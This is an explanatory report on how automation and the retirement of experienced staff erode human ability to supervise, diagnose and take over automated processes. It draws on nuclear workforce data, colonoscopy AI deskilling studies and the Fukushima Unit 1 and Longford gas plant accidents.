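# Keeping People Able to Oversee Automated Processes as Experienced Staff Retire

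## Human oversight of automated processes and the retirement of experienced staff

Nuclear power plants, electricity grids and chemical works run mostly under automatic control while a small crew watches. The crew is there to step in when the automation fails or when something happens that its designers did not plan for. In many of these industries, the people best able to handle such situations learned the process years ago by running it themselves, and they are retiring. Often their employers are automating the work they learned from at the same time.

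In a pressurised-water reactor at full power, the reactor's heat boils water in large vessels called steam generators, and an automatic controller holds the water in each one at a set level by moving a feedwater valve. If the level sensor the controller relies on drifts slowly upward, the controller closes the valve a little to correct an excess that does not exist, and the real level falls while the reading stays where it should be. An operator sees that less water is entering the vessel than is leaving it as steam, checks the vessel's other level sensors, concludes that one sensor is faulty, switches the valve to manual and restores the level by hand. If nobody does this in time, a separate protection system shuts the reactor down.

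Seeing the mismatch is *supervising*, which means noticing that an automated process, or the automation itself, is not behaving as it should. Tracing the mismatch to a sensor is *diagnosing*, which means working out what is wrong and why, well enough to choose a response. Moving the valve by hand is *taking back control*, which means bringing the process to a safe state, or keeping it running, when the automation fails or someone switches it off. *Oversight capacity* is the ability of current staff to do all three in time.

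An operator can have one of these abilities without the others. An operator who notices the shortfall but blames a weak pump may start a second pump, which does little good while the controller holds the valve partly shut. Another may understand the fault but still overfill the vessel because they last moved that valve by hand years ago.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when the risks require it. The definition comes from research on artificial intelligence but fits a power plant well enough. They judge oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. They say that to intervene, the overseer must understand enough to recognise that action is necessary and must have the means to carry it out. Diagnosis falls under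 the first condition, but it should be named separately because a person can know that something is wrong without knowing what the problem is.

Gaube and colleagues also rank what effective oversight can achieve by how demanding it is. The least demanding level is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The next is error detection, and the most demanding is a partnership in which person and machine together outperform either alone. The steam-generator case does not quite fit that ranking, because nothing signalled that a handover was due and the operator had to detect the error before taking over. Gaube and colleagues do warn that bad arrangements can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. A crew that has all the controls it needs but knows too little to use them is in much the same position.

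### What experienced staff know, and how plants lose it

When a turbine suddenly draws more steam from a steam generator, pressure in the vessel drops, the bubbles in the boiling water expand and the measured water level rises, even though the vessel is losing water. Adding cold feedwater can make the level dip before it climbs. An operator who reacts to the first change in level therefore makes matters worse. Training manuals describe this effect, but operators learn by practice how long to wait on their particular unit and how far to open the valve at low power.

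That second kind of know-how is *tacit knowledge*, which a person uses but has not written down and often cannot fully state. In *FY 23 ION-Based Approaches to Address Labor and Knowledge Retention*, an Idaho National Laboratory study, Remer, Hall and colleagues (2023) contrast it with explicit knowledge, such as job content and procedures, which is fairly easy to write down and pass on. They also count a company's history and culture as tacit knowledge, since people learn these from shared experience.

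A plant can lose such knowledge through *expert attrition*, the loss of experienced staff through retirement, resignation or transfer. It can also lose knowledge through *skill decay*, the loss of a learned skill through lack of use, which can affect even an operator with thirty years in the same job.

How often operators use a skill depends partly on the *degree of automation*, meaning how much of the sensing, deciding and acting a machine does in place of a person. Engineers once treated this as a matter of assigning each task to either a person or a machine, as in Paul Fitts's famous 1951 list of what each does better. Remer and colleagues reproduce the list and report the standard objection that person and machine usually share a function. In the steam-generator case, the machine did nearly all the sensing and acting on an ordinary day, and the operator's share became large only when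 the sensor drifted.

### The age of the nuclear workforce

Utilities built most of the world's present nuclear plants in the 1970s and 1980s and hired people to run them. According to Nuclear Engineering International, very little growth followed, so the industry had few reasons to recruit a second generation. Someone who started work at 25 in 1978 turned 65 in 2018. The plants are outlasting these careers. *Factors Affecting Hiring and Retaining the Nuclear Workforce* (Marler and Heler, 2023) reports that 61 plants in the United States had completed a first licence renewal by 2023. A second renewal extends a plant's operation from 60 years to 80.

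The best international comparison comes from the International Energy Agency's survey of energy employment, published in December 2025. For every young worker entering a nuclear job, 1.7 workers are approaching retirement. The ratio is 1.4 in electricity grids and 1.2 in the economy as a whole. Across the energy sector in advanced economies, 2.4 workers are nearing retirement for each one under 25. The agency expects two out of every three new energy hires between now and 2035 to replace people who retire.

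Sources disagree about whether the American nuclear workforce is still old. Vinoski writes in *The Nuclear Workforce* (2026) that skilled nuclear staff are older than the average for industry. Marler and Heler report that many plants began replacing their first generation of staff between 2007 and 2011, and that most of the retirements had happened by 2020. In *Securing the Future* (2026), a study of the nuclear security workforce, McAllister finds that the civil industry is now "skewing younger", with a dip in the number of middle-aged staff.

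All three can be right, because a workforce with many people near retirement, many recent recruits and few in between can have both a high average age and a growing share of young people. McAllister calls this shape the "age bathtub", a term from a 2022 RAND study of the government's nuclear organisations. For oversight capacity, the shortage of mid-career staff is probably more worrying than the average age, because people with ten or twenty years of experience would otherwise be teaching. If Marler and Heler are right about the timing, much of the loss in American plants has already happened, since most of the first generation has left.

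### Who is leaving

Marler and Heler, who wrote their report for Idaho National Laboratory, also surveyed plant owners about staff turnover. The replies covered 66 percent of the 92 operating US reactors.

| Share of staff leaving in the year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant operators, licensed and non-licensed | 4.1% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| Maintenance workers | 5.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Engineers | 6.9% | 9.0% | 12.8% |
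| Training instructors and course developers | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| All staff | 5.9% | 7.9% | 9.2% |

The 70 percent rise in the operator figures over two years is weak evidence of a rush of retirements. The figures count everyone who left, including young staff who resigned. They also start from the pandemic, when fewer nuclear plant staff than usual left their jobs. Turnover across all nuclear plant staff had reached 9.5 percent in 2019, and Marler and Heler say that the return to about 9 percent should cause no great concern. McAllister adds that most of the people who quit during the wave of resignations between 2020 and 2022 had ten years of experience or less.

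It is better evidence of strain on training, because instructors left faster than the operators they teach. Operator hiring recovered from 3.1 percent of the group in 2021 to 8.0 percent in 2022, more than covering that year's departures. But a licensed operator needs 12 to 24 months of training, and the regulator sets a minimum number of licensed operators for each control room, so a plant cannot quickly make up a shortfall of operators. Shon Hiatt, who wrote the analysis of labour demand in *The Nuclear Workforce*, calls the licensing pipeline the single bottleneck that limits how fast the American nuclear fleet can expand. A newly licensed operator has met the required standard but lacks the experience of a predecessor who had worked shifts for twenty years.

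Newer official figures are mostly job counts. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *3 Workforce Trends in Nuclear Energy in 2025* (2025), the sector employed 67,900 people in 2024, and more than 80 percent of employers in its main branches had at least some difficulty hiring. The department reported a gain of 2,300 nuclear power jobs, or 4 percent, for 2025 in *President Trump’s Energy Dominance Agenda is Delivering for American Energy Workers* (2026). These totals include manufacturers and builders as well as plant staff. They also do not measure experience, so replacing a veteran with a newly licensed operator leaves them unchanged.

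Retirement is much easier to see at the regulator. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026), an audit for the US Congress, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost about 500 staff, net of hiring, between July 2024 and June 2026, and that voluntary retirements account for most of the loss. The commission's staff license reactors and oversee the companies that run them, so the loss affects a second layer of oversight.

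Neighbouring industries have similar but not identical problems. The American nuclear weapons complex employs about 62,000 people. McAllister reports that about 18 percent of them can already retire, while more than half have spent under five years at their present site. US employment in electricity generation of all kinds fell by about a fifth between January 2000, when it was just under 200,000, and January 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the fall partly to plants that became more efficient while their workforce aged. The electricity case comes closest to showing the combined effect of retirement and new technology, but the figures only count jobs and do not show how well the remaining staff would handle a drifting sensor.

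### Why employers turn to automation

An employer who cannot find enough skilled people can try to need fewer of them. Vinoski recommends automation and low-labour reactor designs for this reason, citing Holtec's SMR-300, a small reactor whose automated features should lower operating and maintenance costs. According to McAllister, savings on security staff are a key part of the economic case for small reactors generally, but the assumptions behind those savings have not yet been tested by regulators or in practice. The IEA, however, reports that current uses of artificial intelligence in energy do little to reduce the need for technical workers in construction, operations and maintenance, because most of that work is manual.

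Remer and colleagues argue that automation can reduce the amount of knowledge a plant has to pass on. Much of what veterans know concerns obsolete analog equipment. Good candidates turn down instrument and control jobs when they learn they would be working on it, because they see the experience as a career dead end. Digital replacements need less attention from operators and can diagnose many of their own faults. Replacing the analog equipment would therefore make much of the veterans' knowledge about it unnecessary, and would also make the plant a more attractive place to work. Experts could also diagnose some problems remotely, so one specialist would not have to travel to every plant.

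This argument has considerable merit. A digital controller that compares several level sensors and discards the odd one out would have dealt with the drifting sensor before any operator noticed it. However, Remer and colleagues wrote a scoping study for a programme that promotes digital modernisation, and they argue for the claim about obsolete knowledge but do not test it.

However, they also write in their report that older staff will become "even more relevant" as plants digitalise. Control-room work is shifting from manual operation towards supervision, and they expect it to reward abilities that hold up or improve with age, such as deductive reasoning and resistance to distraction. Defence against cyberattack will need people who know the plant's systems deeply. They cite preliminary findings that years on the job offset, and sometimes reverse, the effects of age on performance. This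 too is a hypothesis, and the research group behind it had proposed methods for testing how age interacts with automation.

The two claims are compatible because veterans have more than one kind of knowledge. Some of it is about the old equipment, such as which controller card drifts in hot weather, how to recalibrate it, and which relay sticks. That knowledge is no longer needed once the equipment is scrapped, but knowledge of the process still is. Water in a steam generator will swell and shrink in the same way whether an analog or a digital controller moves the valve, and whoever takes over from the digital controller will need to know this.

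People often learned how a process behaves while working around faulty equipment. A technician who spent years keeping an unreliable level controller working also saw how the level responds. Replacing the controller removes that work, which is a real gain, but it also removes the chance to learn from it. Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", where she pointed out that automation leaves people with the tasks that are hardest to automate while taking away their practice. Some designers hope to avoid the problem by building plants that never need people to intervene.

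A plant that needs human overseers can lose two fallbacks at once if its experts retire while it automates the work that trained them. If the experts retire but people still run the plant largely by hand, their successors can learn as they did, slowly and with mistakes. If the plant automates while the experts are still there, they remember how to run it without the automation, at least until the skill decays. Direct evidence on the combination is scarce because most studies observe either retirement or automation. Marler and Heler, for instance, broke down departures by job and by type of owner, which cannot show whether the plants losing their operators were also automating the operators' work.

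## How automation weakens the supervision of a process

Psychologists have argued for more than forty years that automating a process makes it harder to supervise. The classic version of the argument is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which draws mainly on the process industries. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people expected. Employers automate a process to depend less on its operators, but Bainbridge argued that employers may come to depend on operators more, and for work the operators can no longer do well.

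### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge called the tasks left over after automation an arbitrary collection, to which the designer may have given little thought.

Much of the work left to the operator is checking that the automatic system is working and, if it is not, taking over or calling someone more experienced. But people monitor poorly when almost nothing happens. In psychologist Norman Mackworth's best-known experiment, people watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported the rare double steps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour. Citing Mackworth's research, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. That is much shorter than a control-room shift, which lasts eight or twelve hours.

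Employers have tried to make operators pay attention by having them log readings at intervals, but people can write down a number without noticing what it is. An audible alarm works better. Someone still has to notice when the alarm fails, which an operator who has seen it work for years is unlikely to do.

The half-hour limit deserves some caution because Mackworth's volunteers had one dial to watch and nothing else to do, whereas a control-room crew moves between displays, talks and does other jobs. The volunteers' performance also declined gradually. In a real plant, the readings most likely to be missed are probably those that nobody has a reason to look at. Automation increases the number of these readings, although Bainbridge noted that people running a plant by hand may overlook them too, since they notice changes mainly in the variables they are using.

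Boredom may also lead operators to turn the automation off. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Whatever their reasons, working manually would have kept them in practice and more alert.

An attentive operator can still miss a fault because the automation hides it. Suppose a small leak opens in the pipe that feeds a steam generator. The water level starts to fall, and the controller opens the feedwater valve a little further to restore it. As the leak grows, the valve keeps opening and the level display stays normal. Once the valve is fully open, the controller cannot compensate any further, and the level drops quickly. An operator who was watching only the level sees the first sign of trouble when there is no margin left to deal with it. Bainbridge called this effect "camouflage". It occurs because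 a control loop is designed to hold one quantity steady against disturbances. She recommended that the automation also monitor unusual movements, such as a valve creeping open, and that automatic systems fail obviously.

Bainbridge's last point concerns checking the computer's decisions, a task she called impossible. The employer installed the computer because it controls the process better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. A computer following fully specified rules can take more measurements into account than a person can, and do it faster, so nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether they look acceptable, and if the employer automated because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor standard to check the computer against. Designers could make the computer work at a pace and by a method that people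 can follow, but this would make it less efficient, and checking would still take effort. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well.

Without repeating the controller's calculations, the operator of a steam generator can see when water is entering the vessel more slowly than steam is leaving it. Rough checks like this catch many faults, but the operator must know which quantities should balance and how far apart they normally run. Bainbridge's "impossible" is therefore too strong for slow processes, though the argument does show that supervising them depends on knowledge of the process.

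### Why operators miss faults

An operator can fail to notice the drifting level sensor because of lapsed attention, automation bias or lost skill. An operator whose attention has lapsed may have stopped looking at the flow readings an hour ago. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated aid's advice, or its silence, without checking. An operator with this bias may see that the flows do not match but take the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong. An operator who has lost skill may look carefully but no longer remember how closely the flows should agree.

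Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, draw nearly the same distinction. They also summarise a 2010 review of automation bias by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people using an imperfect aid miss problems it fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. Experts do this as well, and neither training nor instructions have prevented it. An employer therefore needs to know whether its operators have lost a skill or are leaving it unused. Simulator practice may restore a lost skill, but it will probably do little for operators who leave theirs unused because the aid has flagged nothing.

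A tester can separate the causes by planting known faults in recorded plant data and varying the conditions. The rested operator first works through a short set of recordings with the aid off, knowing that some contain faults. The tester then turns the aid on and includes some faults that it does not flag. Later the tester slips similar faults into a long, quiet watch with the aid off.

| Result | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
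|---|---|---|
| Finds faults when rested and unaided, but misses them late in a quiet watch | Lapsed attention | Better alarms, shorter watches, more active work |
| Finds faults unaided, but misses them when the aid is on and silent | Automation bias | An aid that shows its evidence and how uncertain it is |
| Misses faults even when rested, unaided and told to look | Lost skill, or skill never learned | Practice, or first-time training |

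Gan and Gan propose comparing how people perform with and without the aid, on cases they have not seen before. They would also count false alarms, since an operator who called every recording faulty would otherwise get a perfect score. Their tests do not measure how attention changes over time, so a long watch has to be added.

A low score on the rested, unaided test may mean that a veteran has forgotten how to spot the fault or that a recent recruit never learned. Only an earlier score for the same person can show that a skill has been lost. Few employers are likely to have one unless they began testing before they automated.

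### The colonoscopy study

The closest thing to such a test in everyday work comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use artificial intelligence that marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

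*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using an AI system in November and December 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the change to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

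Before they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). After they had begun using it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations done with the AI switched off (22.4 percent). This fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Adjusting for the patients' age, sex and reason for the examination hardly changed the result, and detection fell at all four centres. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, so the doctors seem mostly to have missed less dangerous growths.

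In a comment published with the study and quoted by The Independent, the gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling", but the study's design does not support a claim that strong. The date determined only whether AI was used after the change. Measuring the effect on skill requires comparing autumn with winter, and anything else that changed between those seasons could have caused the drop in detection. The study had no group of similar clinics that never received AI, which would have shown how much detection fell without it.

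The workload did change. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025) that busier or more tired doctors might have found less. The best check would be how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on that.

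Two other results fit poorly with a general loss of skill. Detection rates fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent for the five women among the doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent for the fourteen men, whose change was small enough to be chance. An unusually good autumn for a few doctors could produce that pattern, and Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centres with the highest starting rates. With the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3 percent, no better than the doctors had managed before it arrived. Weaker doctors helped by a good aid could produce that figure, but heavier workloads or a change in the patients could also explain it, since either would lower detection whether the AI was on or off.

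Even if AI did cause the fall, lost skill is only one possible explanation. Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, which is closer to lapsed attention. Fortune (2025) reported that Romańczyk, who led the research with Budzyń, was surprised by the result and suspected over-reliance. Allan Tucker, another of the Science Media Centre's experts, interpreted the result as automation bias. It cannot be automation bias in the strict sense, because the AI was off and gave no advice, but a habit of waiting for its markings could still have carried over.

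The journal later printed several letters about the study. Levartovsky and Kopylov favoured habit as the explanation, citing an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far over the bowel wall when AI helped them. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, preferred the term "skill reallocation", meaning that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the ability to work without the tool. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials should now test whether the effect is real.

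Doctors' performance with AI can vary within a single day. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, a conference abstract from Montreal, covers 1,700 examinations. With AI on, doctors found adenomas in 49.9 percent of their first three examinations of the day and 39.9 percent of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40 percent all day. Skill doesn't change that quickly, so the drop probably reflects reduced attention, perhaps because doctors tire of the system's markings. By the later examinations the AI no longer helped, but doctors did no worse with it than without it.

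### Attempts to find the effect again

Two larger studies have since looked for a fall in unaided detection, and neither found one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study ran from 2021 to 2023 and analysed 4,712 examinations, half of them without AI, by 53 doctors. Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived.

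*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial about the study, called the result reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system. Over three years, the doctors could also have improved for other reasons, which could offset a loss caused by AI. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), a member of Okumura's team accepted that the study could not cleanly separate the effect of the AI from what the doctors had learned, and judged the research on deskilling too varied for a firm conclusion.

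*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial designed to test whether using AI improves or weakens doctors' own skills. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. The trial measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not need a laboratory result. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then to 36.3 percent after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI.

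The results for the experienced doctors are statistically uncertain enough to allow for a modest lasting loss, but probably not one as large as the Polish fall. But these doctors are a weak test of reliance because the AI had not helped them. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but their final phase came about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

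Pedersen and colleagues suggest why their results differ from those of the Polish study, which shares an author, Yuichi Mori, with theirs. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. This is plausible, but the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline.

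The Polish result is best treated as an unconfirmed warning. A lasting loss of skill after a few months of AI use now looks unlikely, but a temporary change in habits remains possible. This is little reassurance for nuclear plants, because a doctor using AI still steers the camera and looks at every image, whereas a control-room operator may not touch a feedwater valve for months. The studies also followed only doctors who stayed in their jobs, so they cannot show what happens when experienced people leave.

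### What a crew loses when an experienced supervisor retires

An experienced supervisor knows what normal looks like in each mode of operation. Bainbridge's example was batch production, where temperatures and pressures follow a set path over time, so a reading that is normal at one stage indicates a fault at another. Similarly, the water level in a steam generator swings during start-up in a way that would suggest a failed controller at full power. After a sudden shutdown, the level drops sharply as the steam bubbles collapse, so a low-level alarm is expected, whereas the same alarm during steady running means the vessel is losing water.

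Designers can put the correct range for each mode on the screen, but Bainbridge argued that operators will not watch a screen for a fault that almost never happens, and that a computer able to work out the correct range could do the monitoring itself. Adding alarms also has a drawback, because a mass of flashing lights confuses people. Operators can also get used to constant alarms, as they did at the Longford gas plant in Australia before it exploded in 1998. When twenty alarms follow a shutdown, a veteran can recognise that nineteen are normal after a shutdown and go straight to the other one.

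Veterans learned much of this by running the process themselves. *Ironies of Automation* (Strauch, 2017), a tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title, describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated one. The likely reason is that someone who has just moved a control knows what response to expect, so a wrong response stands out. The experiment does not show how long this advantage lasts after a person stops controlling the system by hand.

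Bainbridge thought that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and she warned that nobody could expect later generations of operators to have those skills. Many of those later operators are now in charge at plants that automated early.

When a feedwater pipe leaks and the automation opens the valve further to maintain the level, a veteran who once worked the valve by hand remembers roughly how far it is usually open at full power and wonders why it is now open further. A successor who has only watched the automation sees a normal level and no alarm. The screen also shows the valve position, but it has never mattered during the successor's time in the job. More rest or a better attitude to alarms would not help, because the successor would miss the leak even in a quiet test announced in advance. This differs from skill decay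 because the successor never had the skill.

Gaube and colleagues write that error detection depends partly on how detectable the errors are and how capable the overseer is. The controller makes the leak harder to detect, and when the veteran retires, a less capable person has to look for it. A successor who senses that something is wrong can call someone more experienced, as Bainbridge's operators did, but only while the plant employs someone who has run the process by hand.

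## Why diagnosis depends on knowledge that experts take with them

An operator who notices that a feedwater valve has crept open still has to find out why. Several faults can cause it, and the right response to one can make another worse. For example, starting a second pump makes sense if the first is weak, but if the pipe is leaking, the second pump will push more water out through the leak.

### How an expert diagnoses a fault

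When a steam generator's feedwater valve gradually opens, the pipe may be leaking between the flow meter and the vessel. The pump may be losing pressure. Or the level sensor may be reading too low, so that the controller adds water the vessel doesn't need.

An experienced operator works out how each fault would affect the other readings. A failing pump would lower the pressure upstream of the valve. A leak and a faulty level sensor are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the meter shows more water going in than steam coming out. The operator can distinguish them by checking the vessel's other level sensors. These hold steady or fall if there is a leak, because the leaking water never reaches the vessel, and rise if the first sensor is faulty, because the vessel is filling.

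To reason like this, the operator needs a mental model of how the parts of the plant affect one another, good enough to predict what a fault would do. The model can be rough, and most operators could not write it out as equations, but it has to include the connection relevant to the fault they are diagnosing.

Memory of earlier upsets makes diagnosis faster. Someone who has seen a pump lose pressure recognises the pattern without reasoning it through, and may think of causes that no diagram would show, such as a valve that tends to stick after an overhaul.

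Experts also know which readings to distrust. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a light in the control room went out when the controls signalled a relief valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but the crew thought it had shut because the light was off. An operator who knows that such a light shows the command, not the valve's position, will look for other evidence that the valve has closed.

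Memory can also mislead operators. *Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements* (Conlin and O'Meara, 2004) describes how operators fall back on stored rules when they face an unfamiliar problem. They match a few of its features to a problem they have solved before and apply the old remedy. This is usually efficient, since reasoning from the working model is slow and hard under pressure, but it fails when a new fault resembles an old one and needs a different remedy.

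Much of the evidence that real crews work this way comes from accident investigations, but investigators already know what went wrong and can easily overestimate how clear the clues were at the time.

### What procedures can and cannot do

A plant can write down its experts' diagnoses as procedures, so that a crew seeing a certain combination of alarms knows what to do. But procedures can only cover faults that someone has thought of, and the crew has to recognise which fault it is facing before it can choose the right procedure.

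After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry rewrote its emergency procedures so that crews could respond to symptoms without first diagnosing the cause. If the water level in the reactor is falling, for example, the crew works through a list of ways to restore it. Such procedures address much of the problem well, and the case for relying on expert diagnosis is weaker where they exist. But they still depend on the crew having readings it can trust and knowing which equipment is working. If either condition fails, someone has to work out the state of the plant from the remaining evidence.

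### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, 2011

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. To remove this heat, Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had an isolation condenser, a system the site's other reactors lacked. It had two large water tanks, set higher than the reactor, with tubes running through them. Steam from the reactor rose into the tubes, gave up its heat to the tank water and condensed, and gravity carried the condensed water back down to the reactor. The tank water slowly boiled off, and its steam escaped through a vent in the outside wall.

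This loop needs no pump, so the American Nuclear Society's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the accident lists the condenser among the systems that can cool a reactor without alternating-current power. Only one valve, on the return pipe, had to be opened to start the condenser, because the others were already open. The controls opened it automatically when pressure in the reactor rose too high, and an operator could also open it. But moving the valves and running the control circuits took electricity.

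The earthquake of 11 March 2011 shut the reactor down at 14:46, and the condenser started by itself a few minutes later. It cooled the reactor faster than the operating rules allowed, so the crew closed the return valves and then used one of them to turn the cooling on and off. That valve happened to be closed when the tsunami flooded the buildings about 50 minutes after the earthquake. The flood knocked out the emergency generators and the batteries that supplied the control room.

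The loss of battery power also triggered a safety feature that closes the valves on the condenser's pipes. These pipes carry reactor steam outside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, so a burst pipe would release it. A protective circuit closes the valves if it detects a burst, and its designers made it do the same if power was lost. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* describes this as "fail-dangerous" in the circumstances. Closing the valves is the safe choice if the main danger is a leak, but that afternoon the main danger was a reactor without cooling. The control-room displays had gone dark, so the crew could not see the valves' positions.

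Shortly after six that evening, some battery power came back, and indicator lights showed that valves on one side of the condenser were closed. An operator opened them, and the crew saw steam coming from the vent, which meant the condenser was working. The steam soon stopped. The crew worried that the tank had run dry and closed the return valve again. But inspectors found the tank about two-thirds full that October. The steam probably stopped because other valves on the same pipes, inside the containment where nobody could check them, were closed or nearly closed.

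The site's emergency headquarters was in another building, and its managers did not learn clearly that the crew had closed the valve. They and the company's head office in Tokyo still believed that the condenser was cooling the reactor. The *Interim Report* (2011) of the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations puts "mistaken assumptions" about the condenser first in its contents list of problems in the plant's response.

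At about 21:20, workers got a reading that put the water level slightly above the top of the fuel. This seemed to confirm that the condenser was working, but the reading was almost certainly wrong. The Investigation Committee later explained that the gauge compares the pressure of the water in the reactor with that of a separate column of water kept at a known height. The smaller the difference, the higher the level it shows. If heat boils water out of the comparison column, the difference shrinks, and the gauge can show a safe level in a reactor that is nearly empty.

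The committee wrote that interpreting such readings requires knowing how each instrument works and under what conditions its output would be misleading. It was describing its own reconstruction of the accident, but the managers had needed the same knowledge that night. They recognised their mistake only towards midnight, after a reading showed very high pressure in the containment.

CNIC's *Government Investigation Committee Releases Interim Report*, a commentary by a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, quotes the committee's findings on what the operators had known about the condenser. Nobody at the plant had many years' experience operating it, even counting training and inspection. The operators had apparently "only exchanged oral accounts amongst themselves about limited operating experiences". They had received some training on the condenser, but given what they did on the day,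 the committee could not believe that the training had been effective.

Someone who had often seen the condenser run would probably have known how much steam to expect from the vent, and could have told headquarters that without steam there was no cooling. This might not have saved the reactor, because knowing about the closed valves inside the containment would not have opened them, and TEPCO, the plant's operator, later calculated that fuel damage began early that evening. But a correct diagnosis would have given the site a few more hours to find another way to pump in water, and the managers lost those hours because they thought the condenser was working.

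Unit 1 is mainly a case of knowledge that few people at the plant ever had, and staff departures were at most a minor factor. CNIC treats the episode as a failure to pass know-how to the next generation of operators, but the committee's finding supports a weaker claim. The condenser was a backup that the plant seldom needed, so the plant may never have had many people with long experience of it to lose. Automation played a clearer part, because a protective circuit closed valves without anyone's command, although the flood, rather than the automation, hid this from the crew.

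### The Longford gas plant, 1998

Esso, a subsidiary of the American oil company Exxon, ran a gas-processing site at Longford in the Australian state of Victoria. Its oldest unit, Gas Plant 1, dated from 1969. The plant washed chilled natural gas with a light oil that absorbed the heavier hydrocarbons, then heated the oil to drive them off. Pumps sent the hot oil round again, and on the way it warmed several vessels, including a heat exchanger called GP905 that normally ran at about 100°C.

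Engineers worked at Esso's Longford plant every day until 1992, when the company moved them to Melbourne, about two hours' drive away. Clarke writes in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire* that between 1993 and 1997 Esso also reduced the number of supervisors and made operators responsible for troubleshooting, with training to support the change. The Royal Commission that investigated the explosion and fire found that Esso had not assessed the risks of moving the engineers. It believed operators had picked up vital information by talking informally with engineers on site, and that telephone calls and visits did not replace this.

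The Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, which relies heavily on the Commission's report, describes the events of 25 September 1998. Overnight, very cold liquid had collected in one of the towers where the oil met the gas. The level rose above the gauge's range, and liquid spilled into the oil stream. At about 8:20 a.m., the pumps circulating the hot oil shut down automatically, and the operators could not restart them.

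Cold liquid kept flowing through GP905 with no hot oil to warm it. By 9:30 the vessel had cooled to about −48°C, a temperature at which steel can become brittle and crack. Ice formed on the outside. A neighbouring heat exchanger began to leak, and staff concentrated on that. Late in the morning they shut the unit down, then decided to restart the flow of warm oil to try to stop the leak. After a pump started at about 12:17, the oil heated some parts of GP905 faster than others. This strained a weld, and a few minutes later the vessel broke open.

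The escaping gas caught fire. Two men died and eight were injured. Victoria's main gas supply was off for about two weeks, which affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses, according to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*.

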